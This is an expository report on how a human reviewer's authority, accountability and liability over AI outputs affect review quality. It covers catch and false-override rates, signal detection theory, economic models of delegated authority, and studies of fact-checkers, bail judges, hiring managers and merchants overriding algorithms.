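# How a Human Reviewer's Authority over AI Decisions Affects the Quality of Review

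## Kinds of reviewer authority and how review is measured

In human review of AI, a person (the reviewer) checks what an AI system recommends or decides, before or after the output takes effect. Hospitals, courts, banks and social media companies use it, and some laws require it for decisions with serious consequences. Reviewers differ in whether they can replace the AI's output or only report doubts about it, and in whether they are accountable for the result. These differences could plausibly change how carefully they check and how readily they act, and therefore which errors reach the people affected.

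A reviewer who can override an AI can replace its output with her own decision. For example, software that checks head CT scans for bleeding might mark a scan as clear when there is a small bleed near the edge of the image. If the radiologist reviewing the scan sees the bleed, she changes the report and the patient gets treatment. If she thinks she sees a bleed on the next scan, where there is none, her mistake also changes the report.

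A radiographer, the technician who operates the scanner, might only be allowed to flag a possible error for someone else to decide on. The flag helps the patient only if a senior doctor reads it in time and agrees. A mistaken flag takes up a few minutes of that doctor's time and probably doesn't affect the patient. A consultant who signs the finished report, and whom the patient's family can sue if it is wrong, has a personal reason to study the scan closely or to order another one just in case. But signing the report and being liable for it don't give her the power to change the reading, which the hospital has to grant separately.

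The power to decide is separate from accountability, which is the expectation of having to explain or justify one's decisions to someone, and from liability, which is legal responsibility for harm, with damages or penalties attached. Employers can combine the three in almost any way. The radiologist might override scans for years without anyone asking why, while the radiographer, who decides nothing, defends each of his flags at a monthly meeting. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) found an "accountability-authority asymmetry" in American banks, where automated underwriting systems approved or denied loans and staff had to explain the decisions to customers. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes that responsibility should not exceed authority, and that authority should not exceed ability. This is a sensible rule for designers, but it leaves open how much worse people review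 when an employer breaks it.

The power to decide also depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, where an output takes effect only if a person approves it, from a switch, where it takes effect unless a person steps in. If an overworked reviewer doesn't get to a case, a gate delays it, while a switch lets any error in it through.

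### Formal and real authority

Formal authority consists of the powers and duties that a rule or contract gives a reviewer. Real authority is the reviewer's actual influence on outcomes. The distinction comes from economics, and *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies it to AI at work by examining whether the worker who does a task can act on the AI's output or whether the output goes to a supervisor. Real authority can be larger than formal authority. For example, if a senior doctor accepts all of a radiographer's flags without opening the scans, the radiographer is in effect making the decisions.

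The more common worry is that a reviewer has less authority in practice than on paper. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. According to the paper, an effective reviewer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions that fit the role. A job description can provide at most the causal power. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that whoever chooses which evidence and alternatives the approver sees can shape the decision without having any right to approve it. Approval then risks becoming a formality unless the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually refuse.

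A study that records only what the rules allowed reviewers to do may find that authority has no effect only because the rule changed nothing in practice.

### Counting the errors

The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Measuring that impact means counting several kinds of error.

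The best-known errors come from automation bias, which means giving an automated recommendation more weight than its accuracy warrants, or relying on it instead of checking. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, as when the radiologist passes over the bleed because the software scored the scan as clear. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the software marks a bleed in a healthy brain and she accepts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

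In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors among 80 students doing a simulated flying task. Some of them had a monitoring aid that prompted them when, for example, a gauge went into the red. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Yet students with the aid did better over all 100 events, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The twelve events on which the aid failed could not have shown this overall benefit on their own.

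Measuring a reviewer in the same way requires two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer overrides or flags. Omission and commission errors both lower it. The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer overrides.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer with the power to override corrects 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%. She also wrongly overrides 95 of the 950 correct outputs, a false override rate of 10%. She misses 20 errors and introduces 95, so her review raises the total from 50 to 115 despite the 60% catch rate.

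Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a rise of one percentage point in her false override rate adds 19 times as many errors as the same rise in her catch rate removes. If she catches 60% of the wrong outputs, she breaks even when she overrides 30 correct ones, a false override rate of about 3.2%. This break-even rate falls as the AI becomes more accurate.

All this treats every error as equally harmful, which is often wrong. If a missed bleed does more than about 3.2 times the harm of a false alarm, the reviewer with 115 errors is worth having, because she prevents 30 missed bleeds while adding 95 false alarms. Judging whether review helps therefore requires both rates, the share of outputs that are wrong, and some estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake does.

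Many studies report less than that. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer or otherwise changed their minds after seeing it. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or change their minds. The invented reviewer overrides 125 of 1,000 outputs, or 12.5%. Someone who overrode 125 outputs at random would have the same override rate, but could expect to catch about 6 wrong outputs and spoil about 119 correct ones.

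When a reviewer can only flag decisions, the catch rate can overstate how many errors get corrected. If the radiographer flags 60% of the wrong readings and the senior doctor upholds 80% of those flags, only 48% of the wrong readings get corrected. The senior doctor may also reject many of the radiographer's false alarms, so a mistaken flag does less harm than a mistaken override.

### The threshold and the ability to tell right from wrong

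Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for judgments under uncertainty, explains why the two rates move together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs.

For each output, the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She overrides an output when her impression passes a threshold, which is how much evidence of error she needs before acting. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs, and if she raises it, both numbers fall. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* describes two equally well-trained doctors who look at the same scan and differ only in which mistake they fear. The one who fears missing a tumour will find more tumours and also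 send more healthy people for surgery.

The way out of this trade is better discrimination, which Langer and colleagues call sensitivity: how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. More training or a second test can pull the two sets of impressions apart, and then she can catch more and spoil less at the same time. Researchers estimate discrimination (d′) and the threshold (c) from the two rates:

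d′ = Z(catch rate) − Z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [Z(catch rate) + Z(false override rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination, and a larger c means a higher threshold. For the invented reviewer, d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. If her impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, we can calculate how her results would change if she moved only her threshold, and compare them with those of a reviewer who discriminates better.

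| Reviewer of the same 1,000 outputs | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Higher threshold, d′ = 1.53 | 21% | 1% | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| The invented reviewer, d′ = 1.53 | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Lower threshold, d′ = 1.53 | 84% | 30% | 42 | 285 | 293 |
| Better discrimination, d′ = 2.9 | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 29 |

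With d′ at 1.53, even her best threshold would leave about 47 errors, only about three fewer than the AI makes alone. Telling her to be bolder or more careful will therefore not help much. She has to become better at spotting which outputs are wrong. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the same difficulty with an imaginary diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors insisted on their own view at every disagreement, the hospital's accuracy would fall to 80%.

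A reviewer's authority could affect either the decision threshold or sensitivity (d′). Fear of a lawsuit over a missed bleed might lower the consultant's threshold without improving her ability to read scans. The right to decide might instead lead a reviewer to look harder, which would raise d′; economic models of authority give reasons to expect this under some conditions but not others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the perceived costs of errors and of interventions among the factors that shape how overseers judge what they see, and authority and willingness among those that determine whether they act. It does not estimate how large these influences are.

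Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether sensitivity (d′) or the decision threshold (c) has changed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who answer 84% and 74% of a memory test correctly. Both have a d′ of 2.0, but the second says yes too easily. The threshold can also shift without a clear change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, randomly assigned people to different forms of AI help, or to none, as they judged whether a theme was present in word puzzles; 290 people remained in the analysis. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people without AI. Their c was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation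 had about the same threshold as the group without AI. Participants in every group made the final decision themselves, so the interface alone shifted the threshold. An experiment on authority therefore has to keep the interface the same, or it may attribute an effect of the interface to the reviewer's role.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The cleanest test assigns people to roles at random. If chance decides who can override and who can only flag, the groups should be alike on average in skill and caution, and a gap in their catch rates is down to the role. The experimenter also knows which outputs are wrong, having planted them. (For unfair outputs, as Langer and colleagues note, someone must first choose a standard of fairness.)

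However, most trials of AI assistance randomise something else. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) searched the literature for trials that compare assisted with unassisted decisions and leave the final say to the human. Such trials can measure the effect of AI on people who already have authority, but not the effect of the authority itself. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) comes closer to testing accountability, with an experiment that let a human resources evaluator see how much some workers relied on AI.

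Experiments are also limited because their participants have little at stake. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers. An experimenter can dock a participant's bonus but cannot expose them to a malpractice suit or a ruined career, so laboratory findings about liability deserve more caution than those about the power to decide.

Policy changes let researchers study professionals making decisions with real consequences. If a court starts to require written reasons for departing from a risk score, researchers can compare its decisions before and after, ideally alongside a similar court that kept its old rule. This measures the rule's effect in practice, including when people ignore it. The comparison is unreliable if something else changed at the same time, such as the software or the mix of cases. Errors are also harder to count outside the laboratory,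 because when a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for trial.

Observing existing roles is the weakest way to establish the effect of authority, because roles also differ in many other ways. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 workers, among whom the clinicians made the final decisions and the bank staff explained decisions that software had made. Any difference between the two groups could come from their authority or from other differences between medicine and banking. Hospitals may also give the right to override the AI to their best image readers, who would have caught more errors in any role. Observation can still reveal how much authority reviewers actually have, since an interviewer can ask a radiographer what happened to the last ten cases he flagged.

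## Why the right to decide can change how hard a reviewer looks

Checking an AI's output takes effort, and a reviewer has more reason to make that effort if she can act on what she finds. Economists first analyzed this incentive in ordinary companies and later extended the analysis to AI.

### A model of bosses and subordinates

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, such as the head of a company, and an agent, such as a division manager. They can carry out one project or none. At first all the projects look alike, and some are so bad that neither person would pick one at random. Both can investigate, and the agent learns what every project is worth with probability e and otherwise learns nothing. The principal does the same with probability E. The agent's effort reduces his payoff by g(e), and each extra bit of effort reduces it by more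 than the last.

The principal and the agent may prefer different projects. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's is worth b to him. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB, and if the principal's goes ahead, the agent gets βb. α and β are above 0 and at most 1. The closer they are to 1, the more the two people's interests agree.

Suppose the principal has formal authority, meaning the right to decide. If she knows what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent knows, she approves his proposal, because his favourite is still better for her than no project. The agent then has real authority, although the principal still has formal authority. This happens more often when she has too much other work to investigate the projects herself.

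If the agent has formal authority instead, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed and takes the principal's suggestion only when he isn't. The right to decide matters when both are informed. In that case, the agent gets b if he has the right, but only βb if he doesn't, because his research is wasted. Aghion and Tirole show that giving the agent authority raises his effort and lowers the principal's, so she gains his initiative but loses some control over the choice. Both effects are weaker if she can reverse his decision later but would lose a lot by doing so.

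Authority also affects what the agent tells the principal. An agent who makes the decision benefits when the principal is better informed, since he can use her suggestion if his own search fails. If the principal makes the decision and wants something very different from what the agent wants, the agent may keep useful information to himself, because a better-informed principal will overrule him more often.

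The right to decide can also make someone work less. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who already knows of an option that suits him but harms the principal. Suppose his favourite project is worth 1 to him, the known option is worth 0.7, and effort e costs him e²/2. If he has the right to decide, investigating can gain him only 0.3, so he chooses an effort of 0.3. If the principal decides, and she is informed 20% of the time, he chooses 0.8. A reviewer who can finish early by accepting every AI output is in a similar position. Aghion and Tirole propose forbidding the harmful option or letting the principal veto it.

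### Giving the final decision to a human or an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the principal's own investigation with an AI. E is now the chance that the AI finds the principal's favourite option, which it does at no extra cost, and e is still the human's effort. The human knows how good the AI is. Before the human starts work, the principal decides whether the human or the AI will have the final say.

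If the human decides, his expected payoff is:

eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

With probability e he finds his favourite option and picks it. Otherwise he accepts the AI's recommendation, if there is one, and gets βb. If the AI decides, his expected payoff is:

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

Now his own finding counts only when the AI has found nothing.

He keeps adding effort until the next bit would cost him as much as it brings in. Differentiating each payoff with respect to e gives the two conditions:

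Human authority: (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e)

AI authority: (1 − E)b = g′(e)

The left side is what extra effort is worth to him. Because β is at most 1, this value is at least as large under human authority as under AI authority, so he works at least as hard when he has the final say. The difference between the two left sides is E(1 − β)b. It disappears when β is 1, because he then likes the AI's choice as much as his own and gains nothing from the right to reject it. He works less as the AI gets better, whoever decides. Athey and colleagues describe this temptation to leave the work to the AI as falling "asleep at the wheel".

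The principal cares about the result as well as the effort. Her expected payoffs are:

Human authority: eαB + (1 − e)EB

AI authority: EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose an AI finds the answer 80% of the time (E = 0.8), with α = 0.9, b = B = 1 and an effort cost of g(e) = e²/2. Then g′(e) = e, so the two conditions give the human's effort directly.

| β | Who decides | Human effort | Chance that the human or the AI finds an option | Principal's payoff |
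|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Human | 0.6 | 92% | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | AI | 0.2 | 84% | 0.836 |
| 1 | Human | 0.2 | 84% | 0.82 |
| 1 | AI | 0.2 | 84% | 0.836 |

When β is 0.5, giving the human the right to decide triples his effort and cuts the chance that nobody finds anything from 16% to 8%. The principal gains more from this than the 0.1 she loses when the human picks his own favourite over hers. When β is 1, she gets no extra effort in return for that loss, so she does better if the AI decides.

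The last comparison depends on how ties are broken. At β = 1 the human would be just as happy with the AI's choice as with his own, but in the equations he still picks his own. If he deferred to the AI whenever it had found something, the two arrangements would be equally good for the principal. At β = 0.9 there is no tie, and AI authority is still better for the principal, at 0.836 to 0.828. With these numbers, human authority is better for the principal whenever β is below 0.8.

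The working paper also gives a shortcut for comparing the two arrangements with cost functions like this one, but its ratio of the two efforts appears to be inverted. In this example the shortcut reduces to αβ ≤ 1, which is always true and would mean the AI should always decide. The payoff equations give the opposite answer when β is 0.5.

Athey and colleagues also show that a better AI can leave the principal worse off, because the human relies on it. In the example, a human with no AI would search until he was certain to find his favourite, and the principal would get 0.9, more than in any row of the table. This result is extreme because the example assumes searching is so easy, but it illustrates why they think a firm might deliberately choose a less reliable AI, or one whose recommendations the human particularly dislikes, to keep him working.

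### From finding options to checking answers

The model describes a search for options, whereas a reviewer looks for errors. In the model's basic version, the AI either finds the principal's favourite option or returns nothing, so it never gives a wrong answer. The human overrules it because he wants something else. The model fits judges fairly well if they depart from a risk score because they have different aims. It fits a radiologist less well, because she and the hospital both want the correct reading. Her β is so close to 1 that the model predicts the right to decide adds almost no effort.

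A reviewer who can override the AI could still have a reason to work harder than one who can only flag errors, because other people may ignore flags. Suppose a share p of the AI's outputs is wrong, the reviewer's effort is measured by her chance of spotting an error, and getting an error corrected is worth b to her. An extra unit of effort is then worth pb if she can override the AI. If she can only flag errors and the person in charge acts on a share q of her correct flags, it is worth pqb. With 5% of outputs wrong and 80% of correct flags upheld, these values are 0.05b and 0.04b. In this simple calculation, the right to decide strengthens her incentive when some correct flags are ignored, even if everyone wants the same thing. But both incentives are weak because the AI is rarely wrong.

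The value of b matters at least as much. A reviewer on a fixed salary may gain little from a correct decision beyond professional pride, in which case the right to decide gives her little extra reason to look. Athey and colleagues leave out blame, which economists usually study with models of liability. They also leave out fatigue, so the human in their model is as alert on the last case of the day as on the first. Their e represents only how likely he is to find something. Looking more carefully might improve a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones (d′), but the model does not cover how much evidence she needs before she acts.

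### Does holding authority make people work harder?

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested Aghion and Tirole's model in a Zurich laboratory experiment that did not involve AI. The 504 participants, mostly students, played a card game in pairs of one principal and one agent. One of the 36 cards lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, one was best for the agent, and 33 paid nothing.

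Each player chose an effort from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of learning where all the cards were. Players gave up about 0.06 points for an effort of 5 and 25 points for an effort of 100. The principal could keep the right to choose the card or give it to the agent. Whoever lacked that right could only recommend a card.

Players earned 40 points from their own favourite card and either 20 or 35 from the other player's favourite, depending on which of four versions they played. In all but one session, agents chose how much effort to make with the right to decide and how much without it before they learned which applied, so the researchers could compare the same people's effort with and without authority.

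| Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's effort without authority: predicted / actual | Agent's effort with authority: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 25 / 14.3 | 55 / 68.3 |
| 20 | 35 | 35 / 17.3 | 55 / 65.1 |
| 35 | 20 | 25 / 22.8 | 45 / 68.1 |
| 35 | 35 | 35 / 26.5 | 45 / 58.7 |

Authority raised effort in all four versions, as the model predicts, but the increase was much larger than predicted, at 32 to 54 points rather than 10 to 30. Effort was similar in the session where agents made only one choice, so asking for both efforts at once probably didn't lead them to exaggerate the contrast.

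Agents without authority had some reason to hold back, because they expected the principal to work hard. On average, their effort was close to the best response to that expectation. But many gave up. Depending on the version, agents without authority chose zero effort between 28.5% and 50.3% of the time, even though a little effort cost almost nothing.

Resentment doesn't seem to explain this. In an extra treatment, a virtual coin toss decided who had authority, so agents couldn't blame the principal for keeping it, but their effort was not significantly different. Fehr and colleagues think regret is a better explanation. People may regret doing the research if they are then overruled, or regret not trying harder if they have the final say and find nothing. In a separate task, the researchers offered participants small gambles and treated refusals as a sign of regret aversion. With each additional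 gamble they refused, participants were 5.9% more likely to choose zero effort when they lacked authority. This is only modest evidence for the explanation, since people can refuse a gamble for other reasons.

Principals were also reluctant to give authority away. In the two versions where, according to the model, they should always give it away, they did so 35.5% and 42.7% of the time. Those who did earned 30.4% and 44.5% more than those who kept control. In a longer game of 50 rounds, principals still gave authority away only 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds. Those who gave it away and were then overruled became less likely to do so again, although they earned no fewer points than if they had learned nothing. Some employers might likewise keep the final say when they would get better work by giving it to a reviewer.

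This is good evidence that the right to decide can raise effort by itself, because the same people made both choices. It's weaker evidence about reviewers. Players in the game bought effort from a price list, whereas a reviewer has to stay attentive on her hundredth scan. The effect may not need much conflict of interest, since authority raised the agents' effort by 32 points even when the other side's favourite was worth 35 points instead of 40. But Fehr and colleagues did not test the case where both sides want exactly the same thing, which is the closest to a radiologist and a hospital.

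### Effort when the AI is confident

The models also predict that people will work less when the AI is more likely to be right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) tested this with an online fact-checking task. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of $20 that grew with their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true.

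In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, with the AI's probability for each statement on screen. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability that it was true was 100% than when it was 50%. This is sensible up to a point, because people gain less from research when the AI is almost certainly right.

But people who did less research didn't just accept the AI's answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, barely better than the AI's 73.3%, and they and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, against 50% for the AI. When the AI was more confident, giving a probability below 33% or above 69%, people overrode it too often and would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers.

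Agarwal and colleagues trace this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that participants would have been right 1.7 percentage points more often if they had correctly judged the reliability of their own information, but only 0.1 points more often if they had given the AI's information its proper weight. By contrast, radiologists in an earlier study were roughly correct about the reliability of their own information but gave the AI's too little weight, so the result for amateurs may not apply to professionals.

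In the second stage, 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. When people made every decision, showing them the AI's probabilities reduced their average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and the share of statements for which they used outside sources from 69.4% to 63.0%. The difference in time disappears when the comparison uses only the first arrangement each person saw, although that leaves only a fifth of the data. By the researchers' estimate, the drop in effort made people's own information lead to the right answer only 0.1 percentage points less often, and showing the AI's probabilities raised their final accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

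The effect can be larger. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. Agarwal and colleagues report that more precise AI assessments cut the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and that overall accuracy was higher with the less precise AI. Athey and colleagues warned of this result, which may depend on how much people can learn by looking for themselves.

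Neither experiment tests how authority affects effort, because the fact-checkers made the final decision on every statement they saw. The experiments varied the information the fact-checkers got and which statements reached them.

### Which cases to automate

Agarwal and colleagues use their results to decide when a person should have the final say. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it labels the statement true when x is above 50% and false when x is below, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers compare this with V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when shown x. They automate the decision if the AI's accuracy is higher and leave it to a person otherwise.

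For example, when x is 81%, the AI alone is right 81% of the time and the researchers estimate that people are right about 79% of the time, so the AI should decide. When x is 50%, the AI is right 50% of the time and people an estimated 62%, so a person should decide. In the first-stage data, people did better than the AI only when x was between 33% and 69%.

The second stage tested this rule. Accuracy was 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest with its probabilities on screen, compared with 72.3% when people decided everything with the AI's help and 73.3% when the AI decided everything. Most of the benefit came from dividing up the cases, since accuracy was still 74.7% when people decided the uncertain ones without seeing the AI's probability for each statement.

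The rule treats reviewers' behaviour as fixed, but reviewers with more at stake or better training might do well on a wider range of cases. It also counts every error as equally bad, which suits fact-checking better than it suits checking a scan for bleeding.

In the 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web search. They assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as the 2024 participants had responded to GPT-4o's. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw Sol's probability and had the final say on every statement, the predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Under the best division of work, people would still decide 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would be only 0.4 percentage points higher than with Sol alone. The gain is small because most of those statements are near the edge of the range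 where people do better.

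## Reviewers who can override the AI

A reviewer who can override an AI can fail in two ways. She can leave a wrong output in place, which lowers her catch rate, or replace a correct output with a wrong one, which raises her false override rate. The online fact-checkers who overruled GPT-4o when it was confident lost accuracy through mistaken overrides. A remedy for one failure can worsen the other, as when a rule that makes overrides harder would prevent some mistaken ones but also some useful ones.

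Almost everyone in the studies below could override the AI, so most of the studies can't show whether people would check more or less carefully if they couldn't.

### Bail judges and a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States from October 2016 to March 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which meant missing a court date or committing a new crime. The researchers measured new crimes by new arrests.

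An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for each risk, using facts such as age and prior arrests. It recommended detention for everyone with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases, and release for the rest. Judges could overrule the algorithm for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Altogether, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

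These judges had the final say but investigated little. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant nothing. They might have investigated even less if they could only have advised someone else, but the city had no such judges for comparison.

### Measuring the quality of an override

A judge can override the algorithm without doubting its predictions. If she is more lenient than its designers, she may agree about which defendants are riskiest and still release more of them. Angelova and colleagues separate leniency from skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they estimate what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The effect of her overrides is then:

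ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the same release rate)

M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A positive ΔM means the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate. Because both sides release the same share of people, the comparison tests only how well each ranks defendants by risk.

Court records give M for the judge directly. M for the algorithm is harder to find, because the algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Using only the low-scoring defendants whom judges did release would have made the algorithm look better than it was if judges had detained the riskiest people at each score.

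The researchers got around this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants on average. For all defendants up to a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone free. Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the line didn't have to extend far beyond the data.

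The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing, who made up just over 80% of the total. The researchers repeated this at other scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate for every release rate from just under 70% to 100%. If a judge released just over 80% of her defendants and 17% of those released committed misconduct, her ΔM would be 3.2 percentage points, the difference between her rate and the algorithm's 13.8%.

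Without random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers also estimate that following the algorithm at the existing release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

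They also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This figure has a standard error of 14.1 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 97%. It is much less certain than the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, for which the interval starts at about 78%.

Among the defendants judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, because judges released only 83% of defendants. About 13.2 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct, and releasing all 100 would have raised that to an estimated 14.7.

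Differences in judges' aims don't seem to explain why so many did worse than the algorithm. A judge who cares mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates, but when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse. Racial fairness doesn't seem to explain the result either. About a third of the judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same risk, and fairer judges also tended to be more accurate.

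### What the better judges did differently

An estimated 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The data were too noisy to identify them individually, so Angelova and colleagues labeled judges low-skill if they had very probably done worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group is therefore broader than the best 10%, and some of its members may have done worse than the algorithm. The differences between judges were not just luck. After the researchers allowed for noise, a judge's performance in the first half of her cases had a correlation of 0.64 with her performance in the second half.

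The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference to which group a reviewer was in. Only a background in police work did, with former officers 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The actual high-skill judges did better than the model imitating them, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Compared with the algorithm, high-skill judges lowered the misconduct rate by 1.5 percentage points and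 low-skill judges raised it by 3.5.

Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race when they explained how they set money bail, while high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

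Low-skill judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting another trial. A different judge had usually released that person, so the case was little guide to anyone else's risk. Yet over the four shifts after such a case, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while those of high-skill judges hardly changed. The low-skill judges became more cautious but no more accurate, since the researchers found no change in misconduct among the defendants they released.

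The high-skill judges may owe some of their success to the conditions they imposed rather than to better prediction. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision before trial. If these conditions kept some defendants out of trouble, the judges would appear better at picking safe defendants than they were.

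Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also found in an experiment that professional radiologists performed better on average when they had information about the patient that the AI did not have. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own impressions. If a radiologist and the AI have both reacted to the same shadow on an image, for example, treating their assessments as independent counts the same evidence twice.

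### Managers and merchants

Companies also have to decide whether managers may overrule a test or a forecasting tool. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined managers who hired workers for low-skill service jobs. Fifteen firms introduced a job test at 131 locations at different times, and managers could make exceptions to its recommendations. Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that if managers make exceptions because they know something useful about an applicant, those who make more exceptions should not end up with worse workers.

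In fact they ended up with worse workers, which suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. Managers chose when to make exceptions, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give. The result is also an average, so a firm could still have a few managers whose exceptions were worth keeping, just as the court had a few such judges.

Field experiments in retail are a more direct test because they compare human intervention with automation alone. At a retailer of replacement car parts, merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. One possible reason is that the tool has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant's knowledge is more useful.

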